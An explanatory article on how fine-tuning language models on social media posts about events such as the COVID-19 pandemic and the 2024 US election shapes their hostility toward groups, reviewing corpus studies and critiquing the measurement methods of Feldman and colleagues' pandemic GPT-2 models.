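# Bias in language models fine-tuned on social media posts about specific events

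## How a model learns from posts about one event

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers often adapt an existing model by training it further on a smaller collection of writing. When that collection consists of social media posts about one event, such as a pandemic or an election, the model can pick up the attitudes in the posts as well as their vocabulary and facts. Posts about a crisis often blame or mock groups of people, and a model trained on them may produce similar hostility when asked about those groups.

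The founding studies date from 2021 to 2023 and used models that are now obsolete. *Analyzing COVID-19 Tweets with Transformer-based Language Models* (Feldman, Tiwari and colleagues, 2021) used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's predictions. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (Wald and Pfahler, 2023) used GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion. The training data in both studies included event corpora, which are collections of posts about one event, usually gathered by keyword or hashtag. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use far more capable models and focus more on how far the effects of a narrow dataset spread.

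### Next-word prediction and fine-tuning

A language model takes some opening text, such as a question, and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. To produce text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The opening text is called the prompt, and the text that follows is called the completion.

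During training, the program compares the model's probabilities with the word that comes next in a training text and computes a loss. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines this loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 5% gives 3.00. The program averages the loss over many words, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true or decent, so if a post slanders a group, the model is trained to predict the slander.

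Developers first pretrain a model this way on enormous amounts of text. Most then train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. The base model is the model before the training under study, so it may be a raw text predictor or a finished assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Continued pretraining is fine-tuning on plain running text by next-word prediction, as if the new posts had come at the end of the original training data. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025) uses "fine-tuning" more narrowly, only for training on labelled task data. Jurafsky and Martin use the wider sense, which suits work on social media better because some researchers feed in posts as running text and others arrange them as messages and replies.

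### Why researchers train models on such posts

One purpose of this fine-tuning is to study opinion. Feldman and colleagues wanted to "poll" a model trained on pandemic tweets instead of polling people, because a model will complete any sentence a researcher starts, whereas the posts may never address the question directly. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, fine-tuned separate models on tweets by committed supporters of each main US party, then compared the completions with answers to a national election survey. The completions matched the survey much more closely than the results of several simpler methods did. Researchers studying opinion want the model to absorb the bias in the posts, so a neutral model would be useless to them.

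Others want to imitate users. Commercial models are too polite to stand in for people arguing online, and *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) describes fine-tuning on social media data to correct this. It is less clear how much of a person's views a model learns from this training. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of about 8 billion parameters to predict individual users' replies. Their data included German posts they had collected using political keywords. For one of the models, Llama 3.1, a measure of word overlap with the real German replies rose from 0.065 to 0.095, while a measure of distance in meaning barely changed, from 0.509 to 0.504. Both measures improved in English. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model sound more like the people in its corpus without making it much better at predicting what they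 would say.

A third purpose is to keep models current. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes continued pretraining as a way to adapt a model to a new period without starting over. In *TimeLMs* (2022), Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues did this with 4.2 million additional tweets every three months. They asked each version to fill the gap in "I keep forgetting to bring a ...". The top answer was "bag" in the first quarter of 2020, "mask" in the second and third, and "bag" again in the fourth. These models predict a missing word from the words on both sides rather than predicting the next word, and the tweets were a general sample rather than posts about one event. The pandemic still changed the models' predictions, and training on later tweets reversed the change.

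### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a certain opening phrase about a group appears in many posts of an event corpus. In 40% of those posts a hostile continuation follows, and in 60% something else does. The base model gives the hostile continuation a probability of 5%. Treating the continuation as a single choice between two outcomes, the average loss when the model gives the hostile one probability p is

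L(p) = −[0.40 × ln(p) + 0.60 × ln(1 − p)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 5%, the hostile posts contribute 1.20 and the rest 0.03, for a total of 1.23. Nearly all the loss comes from the hostile posts, because the model gave them so little probability. Raising p to 20% cuts the loss to 0.78, and at 40% it reaches its minimum, 0.67. Beyond that point it climbs again, to 0.87 at 70%. Training therefore pushes the model toward the corpus rate from either side, and a base model that started at 70% would become less hostile after this phrase. The push on the model's internal score for the hostile continuation is proportional to the remaining gap, which is 0.35 at the start and zero at 40%.

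The relevant rate is the share of hostile posts among those that open with this phrase. If only 2% of all posts in the corpus were hostile, but 40% of those with this opening were, the model's rate of hostile continuations after the phrase would still move toward 40%.

Training moves a model towards the minimum of its loss, but real training runs may stop before they reach it. Wald and Pfahler stopped after two passes through their data, because models trained for longer tended to return to the forum's favourite themes regardless of the prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that next-word training favours probabilities that match the frequencies in the text, and that models may lose this match after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward preferred answers.

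Direct evidence of the pull comes from *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on replies from Reddit communities concerned with urban well-being. It rated how positive or negative replies were and compared the distribution of ratings in the model's output with that in real replies. On a scale where zero means identical, the difference was 0.30 before fine-tuning and between 0.07 and 0.11 after it, depending on how it grouped users. This result concerns only tone, and a corpus can be gloomy without being hostile to anyone.

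The rates found by counting completions also depend on the settings used to generate the text. Many systems sample at a low "temperature", which favours likely words. At a temperature of 0.5, the hostile outcome in the example would appear in about 0.3% of completions before training and about 31% after, instead of 5% and 40%. A program that always chose the likelier outcome would never produce the hostile one, before or after training.

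### Prompts that the corpus does not contain

The worked example covers a phrase that occurs in the posts. It yields no figure for a differently worded prompt, a question about another group, or a request unconnected with the event. Training alters parameters that the model uses for all text, so some effect elsewhere is plausible, but its size and even its direction depend on how the model relates the two prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an equation for this, taken from work by Ren and Sutherland. One small training step on prompt x with continuation y changes the log-probabilities of continuations after another prompt x′ by roughly

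Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

Here η is the step size, and G is the gap between what the model predicted for x and what the post contained, which averages 0.35 in the example. A depends on the model's current predictions for x′. The important term is K, which measures how much a parameter change made for x also shifts the model's output for x′. If K is near zero, training on x barely changes the output for x′. The frequencies in a corpus help determine G, but counting posts cannot determine K, because K depends on the model.

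Experiments have found both very narrow and very broad effects of fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of fictional celebrities, with some names always placed before the description. When given the description and tested for one of these names, the model had near-zero accuracy. It tended to choose wrong names that had come last in other training sentences. Fine-tuning did produce above-chance accuracy on reversed statements when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

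Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found the opposite pattern with opinions. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose. None of the training answers went beyond economics, but the model's answers shifted rightward on most of the other topics they tested, including criminal justice. When asked simply for its view of Black people, the model attributed remaining disparities mainly to "differences in acquired skills and preferences rather than ongoing discrimination".

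Part of that result may not be ideological. The right-trained model's score, where 0 means no extreme content, rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts probing for hard-right views, but it also rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts probing for hard-left views. An ideological lean alone would not obviously produce the second increase, which looks more like a general loss of restraint. The training answers were also written by AI, not taken from social media. Still, the two experiments make any blanket assumption about unseen prompts hard to defend. To learn how an event-trained model portrays a group, a researcher has to prompt it about that group, and about others for comparison.

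### Hostility, tone and insult

Hostile framing means presenting a group as blameworthy, dangerous or contemptible, with or without slurs. For example, one of Feldman and colleagues' pandemic models used no slur when it likened Chinese people to "a snake eating bats in a cauldron". Representational bias is a systematic difference in how a model portrays comparable groups. A model can be hostile without this bias if it insults every religion equally, or biased without hostility if it praises one religion and describes another neutrally. Fine-tuning can also cause a separate problem, general loss of safe behaviour, which weakens a model's refusals and caution on all subjects, whatever the corpus contained about any group.

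Researchers can rarely read all the completions they generate (Wald and Pfahler produced 93,100), so they rely on automatic ratings. A sentiment score rates how positive or negative a text is, regardless of its subject. Some tools compute it from a dictionary of words that people have rated, with adjustments for negation and emphasis. Wald and Pfahler used one of these, VADER, which gives a number from −1 to 1. They counted anything above 0.05 as positive and anything at or below −0.05 as negative. Other tools are classifiers, models that learn from texts already labelled positive or negative. With both kinds of tool, the score gives little indication of who is the target. Mentions of illness and death lower it even when the text isn't hostile. The word "poor" also lowers it, which penalises completions that repeat a prompt about poor people. Hostile text can also score as positive, as did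 one completion that applied a slur to women and scored 0.649.

A toxicity score rates how abusive or insulting a text is. Developers typically ask people to label a large set of comments, then train a classifier to predict the labels for new text, usually as a number from 0 to 1. Detoxify, which Wald and Pfahler used, also gives a separate score for attacks on someone's identity. Toxicity is a closer measure of hostility than sentiment is, but the scores reflect the labellers' judgements and depend heavily on wording. Wald and Pfahler warn that the word "gay" can itself score as severely toxic, and Jurafsky and Martin note that classifiers wrongly flag harmless text in minority dialects such as African American English. Politely worded contempt can also receive a low score, as when a completion suggesting that asexual people may "suffer from some sort of physical or mental flaw" received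 only 0.25. Wald and Pfahler suggest adding a rating of regard, which measures how a text portrays the person or group it mentions.

### Repeating a post and producing a new sentence

A model that produces a hostile sentence may be repeating a post from its training data. Language models can reproduce passages of their training text, including names and telephone numbers. But a model generates text one word at a time from patterns that many posts share, so it can also produce a hostile sentence that nobody posted.

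Feldman and colleagues searched their collection of more than 18 million tweets for the exact words "For the pandemic, we blame" and found no matches. The sentences their model produced from that prompt therefore could not be whole copies of tweets in the collection. The model could still have copied the words after the prompt, because the same accusation could have appeared word for word in many tweets with a different opening. Researchers can check for this by searching the training posts for long runs of words that match the completion, as they have done for some models trained on online communities. If the search finds a match, deleting the post removes the text that the model copied, but a newly composed sentence has no single source post to delete.

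## What the posts contain: studies of pandemic and election corpora

Fine-tuning pulls a model's rate of hostile output toward the rate in its corpus, so it matters how much hostility the posts contain. Most of the researchers who have measured this wanted to know how people talked about Chinese people or political opponents during an event, and had no plan to build a text generator.

Hateful posts are rare on social media as a whole. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew random samples from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, and three people labelled each of the 240,000 tweets. On average 0.7% were hateful, meaning that they attacked or threatened a person or group over a characteristic such as race, gender or religion. The figure ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Tweets that were offensive because of insults or swearing, but not hateful, were 2.5 to 19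 times as common. In *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech*, Gao, Kuppersmith and Huang (2017) took a random sample of 5,000 tweets from the 2016 US election season and judged 31 of them (0.6%) hateful.

### Hashtags in March 2020

On 16 March 2020 Donald Trump, then US president, called COVID-19 "the Chinese Virus" in a tweet. For a study published in 2021, the epidemiologist Yulin Hswen and colleagues collected nearly 700,000 tweets containing #covid19 or #chinesevirus from the week before and the week after. *Trump's 'Chinese Virus' Tweet Linked to Rise of Anti-Asian Hashtags on Twitter*, by Kurtzman, reports that about 20% of the nearly 500,000 hashtags used with #covid19 were anti-Asian, compared with half of the more than 775,000 used with #chinesevirus.

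Two coders labelled the hashtags by hand without knowing which of the two groups each came from, and they agreed about 94% of the time. They counted a hashtag as anti-Asian if it was hostile to Asia, its people or its culture, showed fear or hatred of Asians, supported restrictions on Asian immigration, used derogatory language, or condoned punishing Asian countries and their people. They did not count conspiracy hashtags such as #wuhancoverup or criticism of Chinese policy in Tibet.

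The coders looked at the tweet and its other hashtags to judge what a hashtag meant, but they labelled only the hashtags, so these percentages are shares of hashtags. A tweet with five anti-Asian hashtags adds five to the count, and hostile wording outside the hashtags adds nothing by itself. The result therefore doesn't mean that half of #chinesevirus tweets were anti-Asian.

Within each group, the anti-Asian share fell slightly after Trump's tweet, from 56% to 50% with #chinesevirus and from 20.2% to 19.7% with #covid19. But the combined share rose from 23% to 39%, because #chinesevirus grew from a minor hashtag into the larger of the two. Someone gathering a training corpus with both hashtags would therefore have collected a much more hostile one in the second week than in the first.

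*Racism is a Virus* (He, Ziems and colleagues, 2020) tested how well hashtags indicate what a tweet says, using hand-labelled pandemic tweets. A classifier that used only the presence of 42 search terms and hashtags found 0.2% of the tweets that expressed anti-Asian hate, while one that used the text found 76%. People add hashtags to gain visibility, and one news item about a White House budget request carried #wuhanvirus. Hateful tweets can also lack any hateful hashtag. The test covered only the 42 terms used for collection, not the far larger set that Hswen's team coded, but its results are a good reason not to treat hashtag counts as a measure of the text.

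He et al. then ran the text classifier over 206 million English tweets from January 2020 to March 2021. It labelled 0.64% as anti-Asian hate, which is close to the rate of all hate in random samples and far below 20% or 50%. Different units and definitions account for some of that gap, and the choice of search terms probably matters too.

### The arithmetic of keyword selection

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 5% of all posts about an event are hostile to some group, and a hashtag appears in 20% of the hostile posts and 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 posts, 500 are hostile, and 100 of those carry the hashtag. Of the other 9,500, 95 carry it. A search for the hashtag therefore returns 195 posts, 51% of which are hostile.

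In general, if h is the hostile share of all posts, a is the share of hostile posts with the hashtag, and b is the share of other posts with it, then

hostile share of the corpus = (h × a) / (h × a + (1 − h) × b)

The result depends on the ratio of a to b, here 20 to 1, and on the starting rate. A hashtag that is rare everywhere can still produce a very hostile corpus if hostile users favour it strongly enough. With the same hashtag and a starting rate of 0.7%, the average in *HateDay*, the hostile share would be 12%.

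Event corpora usually combine several search terms, and adding a common neutral term can sharply lower the share of hostile posts. Suppose the researcher also searches for the name of the disease, which appears in half of the posts of every kind, hostile or not, with or without the hashtag. The search now returns 300 hostile posts and about 4,800 others, and the hostile share drops from 51% to 6%. Similarly, He and colleagues searched for anti-Asian slurs and hashtags but also for "coronavirus" and "covid19".

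The hashtag search also missed 400 of the 500 hostile posts. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes the same trade-off in datasets built from lists of hate words. Its measure of coverage compares the number of hateful posts that lack a listed word with the number that have one, so a dataset selected entirely by such words scores zero, however many hateful posts it contains. A keyword corpus can therefore have a much higher share of hostile posts than the platform did but cover a narrower range of hostility.

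### Hostility, and objections to it

Many posts that contain a hostile phrase argue against it. For *Exploring U.S. Shifts in Anti-Asian Sentiment with the Emergence of COVID-19*, Nguyen, Criss and colleagues (2020) read and coded a random sample of 3,300 US tweets from February to April 2020. Each tweet contained at least one term for a racial or ethnic group and one for the pandemic. Racism or blame appeared in 20%, anti-racism in another 20%, and the pandemic's effects on daily life in 27%. News, politics, calls to action and misinformation were less common.

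Neither of the 20% figures measures only attitudes to Asians. "Blame" includes tweets that blamed Trump for the crisis, and "racism" includes hostility to immigrants in general. The researchers' list of pandemic terms included "xenophobia", which appeared in 2.5% of the tweets they sampled from and probably raised the anti-racism share a little. The balance still matters for training, because a tweet telling people not to say "Chinese virus" contains the phrase, and a model trained on it learns to follow the phrase with an objection.

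He and colleagues also found that hate made up 0.64% of their corpus and counterspeech, meaning posts that oppose hate or defend its targets, made up 0.55%. In the week after a gunman killed six Asian women in Atlanta in March 2021, counterspeech rose about fivefold and hate by 18%. *Anti-Asian sentiment on social media and mental health*, a systematic review, describes 13 million tweets in which anti-Asian terms peaked early in the pandemic and then declined, while counter-hate messages kept increasing. Corpora collected a year apart with the same search terms can therefore be quite different.

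Separating hostility from criticism is harder. He and colleagues count "China let the pandemic get out of hand" as criticism, but if a tweet adds "just like the Chinese", they label it hate, because it blames a people rather than a decision. *Not All Asians are the Same* (2022) describes another classifier with separate categories for hostility to East Asia, criticism of it and discussion of prejudice. Even with written definitions, the two people who labelled tweets for He and colleagues agreed on only 68% of them. The team discarded the rest, so they trained their classifier on the clearer cases.

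Nguyen and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier over 3.4 million US tweets that mentioned a racial or ethnic group. The negative share of tweets mentioning Asians rose from 9.8% in early November 2019 to 16.5% at the end of March 2020, while the share for tweets mentioning Black or Latino people barely changed. The timing of the rise and its restriction to one group are decent evidence that the pandemic affected how people wrote about Asians.

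The levels are much harder to interpret than the change, because some of the difference between the groups may reflect dialect and choice of search terms rather than hostility. About 48% of tweets mentioning Black people were negative throughout, far above the 16.5% figure. However, 52% of all the tweets in the collection matched a single term, a colloquial spelling of the N-word. Some of the sampled tweets use it casually for a friend or for the writer, including one that only wished for a hug during quarantine.

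### Two years of posts about China

Xu and Weiss (2022), in *How Much Hate with #china?*, collected 2,172,333 English tweets posted with #china in 2020 and 2021, leaving out retweets, quotes and replies. They counted a tweet as hateful if any of three hate classifiers flagged it. The hateful share was 2.5% in 2020 and 1.9% in 2021. It reached 8% on one day around Trump's tweet, more than 12% in June 2020 and more than 20% at the end of December 2021. Xu and Weiss could not explain the December spike.

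They conclude that hate under #china was well above the Twitter average, which they take to be the 0.6% found by Gao and colleagues. The comparison is shaky because Gao and colleagues labelled their random sample by hand, whereas nobody checked a sample of the #china labels. They also counted a tweet as hateful if any of three classifiers flagged it, which adds up the classifiers' mistakes. If each classifier wrongly flagged a different 0.7% of harmless tweets, the measured rate would be 2.1% even in a corpus that contained no hate.

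Mistakes on that scale are plausible. Tonneau and colleagues tested a range of hate classifiers using average precision, a score that is high when a classifier ranks hateful posts above the rest. The classifiers averaged 40% on the datasets researchers normally use for testing and 9.4% on the random day of tweets. Many of the false alarms were posts that were offensive but not hateful.

The fall in flagged tweets from 2.5% to 1.9% is more reliable than either figure alone, because the same three classifiers produced both. But the subject of the flagged tweets changed from the virus in 2020 to Taiwan, the treatment of Uyghurs and Chinese loans to Africa in 2021. One of the classifiers, which He and colleagues had trained on pandemic tweets, may have recognised less of the later hostility.

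In *A longitudinal sentiment analysis of Sinophobia during COVID-19 using large language models*, Wang and Chandra (2024) study tweets from six countries (Australia, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan and the United Kingdom) from April 2020 to January 2022. They filtered about 27 million pandemic tweets by keyword, then fine-tuned BERT, an older language model suited to classification, on tweets that people had labelled with ten categories such as "optimistic", "anxious" and "joking". A tweet could receive several labels. "Annoyed" was the most common, with more than 40,000 tweets, followed by "denial" and "official report". The number of matching tweets tended to peak when COVID-19 cases surged.

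Wang and Chandra call all the matching tweets "Sinophobic", meaning hostile to China or Chinese people, but their keywords include "china", "chinese" and "beijing" as well as slurs. Their examples include a report on Chinese solar power and an invitation to get vaccinated in a Chinatown. Another tweet matched because its author had typed "PRC tests" for PCR tests. The emotion labels do not identify a target, and the classifier was only moderately accurate. It labelled a sarcastic tweet thanking China for "Kung-Flu" as joking, and the tweet received a slightly positive score. The study therefore measures negative tone in tweets that mention China rather than hostility toward a group.

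### The 2024 US election

The most recent of these corpora contains far more abuse, though most of it isn't hate toward a group. In *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analysed 726,566 original posts on X (formerly Twitter) from the five weeks around the vote, taken from a larger collection gathered by political keywords. An OpenAI moderation model flagged 15.2% of them as toxic, a broad label that covers violent and sexual content as well as insults. The model flagged 11.8% of all posts for harassment, 4.5% for violence and only 1.8% for hate. A post could fall into more than one category.

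Two other language models sorted the posts by campaign issue and by political leaning. The toxic share varied enormously between issues, as a selection of the results from Cao and colleagues shows:

| Issue | All posts | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 57.8% | 47.8% | 65.8% |
| Racial and gender inequality | 39.2% | 38.9% | 47.4% |
| Immigration | 29.2% | 18.5% | 36.8% |
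| Foreign policy | 21.0% | 27.4% | 28.7% |
| Economy | 5.6% | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| Climate change | 5.2% | 4.9% | 12.1% |

Posts on violent crime were the most likely to be flagged, but those flagged had a lower average score than flagged posts on race and gender (0.55 against 0.69). Cao and colleagues suggest that posts about crime and war often describe violence without attacking anyone. Their method does not distinguish between abuse aimed at a candidate, a private person or a whole group, so the 15.2% can't be used as a rate of hostile framing. It may also understate the amount of abuse, because X could have removed some of the worst posts before collection.

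Across all issues, the moderation model flagged 21.4% of right-leaning posts and 18.9% of left-leaning ones as toxic, a modest difference. But half of the corpus leaned right and only 17% leaned left, so about 70% of the toxic posts were right-leaning. A model trained on this corpus would be trained on far more abuse from the right than from the left, mostly because the corpus contains more right-leaning posts.

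### From the posts to a model's output

These studies report shares of posts or hashtags across a whole corpus. None of them measured how often hostile words follow a particular opening, such as "Chinese people are", which is the rate a model learns most directly in training.

The text used to train a model may also differ from the text that researchers rated. Wang and Chandra removed hashtags when they cleaned their tweets. A developer who selected posts by #chinesevirus and then removed hashtags would keep the posts but delete every hashtag that Hswen's team coded. He, Xu, Cao and their co-authors all excluded retweets, but a training set that includes them would repeat popular posts many times. A toxicity filter would also change which posts the model is trained on.

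Corpus studies also cannot show how a model trained on the posts would describe groups that the posts rarely mention, or whether training would raise or lower the model's hostility, since that depends on the base model too. Feldman and colleagues trained GPT-2 on three keyword datasets from the pandemic, so they could examine completions directly.

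## Questioning models trained on pandemic tweets

Feldman and colleagues started with 18,703,707 US tweets they had gathered since November 2019 using pandemic terms such as "coronavirus", "mask" and "ventilator". They drew three corpora from these tweets, each defined by one keyword, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each. They expected "covid", the everyday word, to capture the views of the general public. They chose "sars-cov-2" because it was more common in scientific contexts, and "chinavirus" for its "arguably racist connotations".

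The covid corpus contained 7,015,582 tweets, the sars-cov-2 corpus 25,768 and the chinavirus corpus 14,950. A tweet with two of the keywords could appear in two corpora. All three models started from the same GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, because the team could not retrain the newer GPT-3 on their own data.

They then gave each model short prompts and generated 1,000 completions per prompt. A program took the first noun or adjective after the prompt as the answer, and a sentiment classifier called Flair labelled each completion positive or negative. The team found their prompts by trial and error. For example, "Dr. Fauci is" could continue with "running" or "very", while "Dr. Fauci is a" more often led to a noun describing Anthony Fauci, a prominent US government adviser on infectious disease. Trial and error is a sensible way to explore a model, but it favours prompts that produce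 striking answers, so the published results may not be typical of everything the team tried.

### Cause and blame

For questions about general opinion, Feldman and colleagues used the covid model. These were the top first nouns in its completions of two prompts:

| "The pandemic was caused by" | "For the pandemic, we blame" |
|---|---|
| Coronavirus, 31% | Trump, 35% |
| Virus, 11% | China, 13.5% |
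| China, 6% | COVID-19, 5.7% |
| Lab, 2% | Media, 5.3% |
| Accident, 2% | Government, 2.6% |

The first prompt mostly produced statements about the virus. The second produced far more accusations, especially against Donald Trump, who was president when the pandemic began. China's share more than doubled between the two prompts, although the model and its training tweets were the same. The word "blame" calls for a culprit, while "caused by" can naturally be followed by the name of a virus. The 13.5% figure therefore applies to one prompt and isn't a general rate at which the model produces accusations against China.

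Counting first nouns also misses some accusations. One completion said that the pandemic was caused by a coronavirus "that originated in a lab in Wuhan", which Feldman and colleagues describe as conspiratorial. Its first noun is "coronavirus", so the count puts it with the neutral answers. The count also cannot separate criticism of a government from hostility to a people, because either kind of completion may have "China" as its first noun. He and colleagues made this distinction when they labelled tweets by hand.

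### Fauci and Trump

The three models differed most clearly in their completions of "Dr. Fauci is a" and "Donald Trump is a". The table gives the percentage that Flair labelled positive:

| Model | Completions about Fauci | Completions about Trump |
|---|---|---|
| chinavirus | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| covid | 33.1% | 28.4% |
| sars-cov-2 | 53.6% | 27.1% |

With 1,000 completions, chance in the sampling has little effect on these figures. The standard error of a percentage, which is the typical size of its random error, is

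√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n the number of completions. This gives 1.1 percentage points for the 13.3% and 1.6 for the 53.6%. The gap between them is 40.3 points, with a standard error of 1.9, so sampling noise cannot explain it. The covid and sars-cov-2 models differ by only 1.3 points on Trump, which is well within the noise.

This calculation shows only what would happen if the same three models generated more completions. Training another copy of GPT-2 on the same tweets would produce a somewhat different model, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. Researchers usually measure the effect of these choices by repeating the training with several seeds (the numbers that determine the choices), but Feldman and colleagues report no repeated runs.

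This omission probably doesn't matter much for the Fauci result. Repeated runs of each model would need a standard deviation of about 14 points for a 40-point gap between two models to be only two standard deviations of the difference. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) found much smaller variation relative to the effect of the data. It describes three training runs on each of two datasets, with bias measured from the model's internal activity. The standard deviations between runs were 0.013 and 0.024, while the gap between the datasets was 0.38.

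Smaller differences are less reliable. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) reports that when only the random seed changed between fine-tuning runs, one toxic-text classifier's accuracy stayed between 79% and 80%, but a measure of its fairness across religious groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. In *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (2024), Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues trained models on 1,163 tweets, varying the mix of happy and sad ones and repeating each mix with ten seeds. The probability of the answer "happy" rose almost linearly with the share of happy tweets, but the runs varied substantially. The chinavirus corpus was about 13 times as large as theirs, but tiny compared with the covid corpus. Feldman and colleagues call their two smaller models noisy.

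Such checks are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes. Cost is less of an obstacle for a model as small as GPT-2. Feldman, Foulds and colleagues fine-tuned 48 models of that size for a later project on restaurant reviews, *Polling Latent Opinions* (2022), and each took two to three hours on a single graphics card.

The comparison between the three keyword models is otherwise fairly well controlled. All three were fine-tuned from the same base model on tweets about the same event, so they differ mainly in which tweets they were trained on. The number of tweets also differs, but it doesn't explain the results, because the two small corpora produced the lowest and highest figures for Fauci and the huge covid corpus produced one in between. Overlap between the corpora would make the models more alike, so it can't explain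 the gap either.

The most likely explanation is that different people use different names for the virus. Someone who tweets "chinavirus" is probably more sympathetic to Trump and less sympathetic to Fauci than someone who tweets "sars-cov-2". If so, knowing that a model was trained on pandemic tweets isn't enough to predict what it will learn, because the keyword used to collect the tweets also affects whose tweets are included. Feldman and colleagues could have tested the models further against real posts, since 427 of their tweets contained the exact words "Dr. Fauci is a" and 1,423 contained "Donald Trump is a". They note that these were enough for statistical analysis but report no such comparison.

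### Groups before and during the pandemic

The prompt most relevant to hostility toward groups was "[group] are like a", which Feldman and colleagues filled in with Americans, Hispanics, Asians, Blacks, Jews and Chinese. They generated completions from their three pandemic models and from GPT2-large, a bigger model that OpenAI had trained on general web text before the pandemic. They reported that sentiment toward every group was much more positive in GPT2-large's output than in that of the pandemic models. In GPT2-large's output, Americans had the most positive score and Blacks the most negative. In all three pandemic models, sentiment toward Chinese people had turned "decisively negative". The team published these results as a chart, without the underlying percentages.

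They present the comparison as one between public sentiment before and during the pandemic, but several other things changed at the same time:

| | "Before" model | "During" models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 774 million | 117 million |
| Training text | Web pages | Web pages, then tweets |
| Subject of the most recent training | General | The pandemic |
| Dates of the most recent text | Up to the end of 2017 | From November 2019 |

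Model size alone can affect measured bias. *StereoSet* (2020) measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped statement about a group to an anti-stereotyped one, with 50 meaning no preference. The smallest GPT-2 scored 56.4 and GPT2-large scored 60.1. Since the larger model was more biased on this test, the difference in size may have partly hidden the effect of the tweets. But a preference for stereotypes is different from negative sentiment, and a larger model could complete "[group] are like a" more or less negatively. The team could have removed this uncertainty by running the prompt on the original 117-million-parameter model, which they already had.

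The platform is a harder problem, because people write differently on Twitter than on web pages, and tweets that begin "Chinese are like a" may rarely end kindly in any year. A model trained on tweets from 2018 might also have produced more negative completions than GPT2-large. Jiang and colleagues note that GPT-2's training data ended in 2017, so the comparison also includes any changes in attitudes during the two years before the pandemic, such as those caused by the trade dispute between the United States and China.

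The fall in sentiment toward every group suggests that at least part of the change was unrelated to whom people blamed for the virus. A gloomier subject or the general tone of Twitter would also lower the scores of Americans and Hispanics. The better evidence for an effect of the pandemic is that Chinese people stood out in all three pandemic models, which fits the rise in negative tweets that Nguyen and colleagues found only for Asians. The pandemic posts therefore plausibly made the models more negative about Chinese people. How much of the change they caused is unknown, because the team trained no model on tweets about another subject. Later experiments with control corpora address this gap.

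Ahnert and colleagues used a design that avoids most of these problems, though they studied mood rather than attitudes to groups. They took the full timelines of 21,576 British Twitter users, on every subject, and trained a separate adapter for the language model Llama 3 8B on the tweets from each of 35 weeks between November 2019 and June 2020. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that leaves the original model unchanged. The base model, platform and panel of users were therefore the same before and after the virus arrived, and the team also equalised the amount of training from week to week.

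The researchers trained three versions of the model for each week, each with a different seed. They gave the models a question from a weekly YouGov survey about how people had felt in the past week, and measured the probability of each possible answer. Both the probability of "scared" and the survey figure peaked around 23 March 2020, when the UK government announced its first lockdown. The models also followed the survey well for "sad", "frustrated" and "bored", but moved in the opposite direction for "optimistic". A conventional emotion classifier gave the same reversed result on the same tweets, which suggests that the mismatch came from how people express optimism on Twitter rather than from the fine-tuning.

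Ahnert and colleagues warn against comparing the probabilities of different answers within a single week, because these probabilities depend on the model's original training, so they rely only on changes over time. The same caution applies to comparing groups in the pandemic models, since a low score for one group may have existed before the model was fine-tuned on tweets.

### Negative sentiment and hostility

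Even a perfectly controlled comparison would have measured sentiment rather than hostility. Flair gave each completion one of two labels, with no neutral option. *Facebook Ad Engagement in the Russian Active Measures Campaign of 2016* (2020) confirms this for the version from that period. In the same paper, Flair had an F-score (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 89.5% on film reviews, against 69.0% and 66.5% for two simpler tools. But that test was close to Flair's training data, which *Tagging sentiment*, a page of its documentation, lists as film and product reviews. A review usually has one subject, so its tone is a good guide to the writer's opinion of it. A tweet can mention a virus, a politician and an ethnic group and be negative about only one of them.

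Flair's lack of a neutral label probably affected the Fauci results. The dominant nouns in the sars-cov-2 model's completions were "professor", "scientist" and "physician", yet Flair labelled 46% of those completions negative. Some may have been critical, but Flair also has to label a plain statement that Fauci is a physician as either positive or negative.

There is a more serious problem with another of the team's prompts, "During the pandemic, [group] have been feeling", which they tested with Asians, "Black folk" and Americans. Completions about Americans most often described stress. Those about Asians commonly said that Asian Americans were "feeling the brunt of discrimination and harassment", and those about Black people mentioned racism and police brutality. A sentiment classifier may well label such sentences negative, although they are sympathetic to the group and any hostility in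 them is toward the people mistreating it. A model trained on many tweets against anti-Asian racism could therefore receive a lower sentiment score for Asians than one trained on tweets that ignored the subject.

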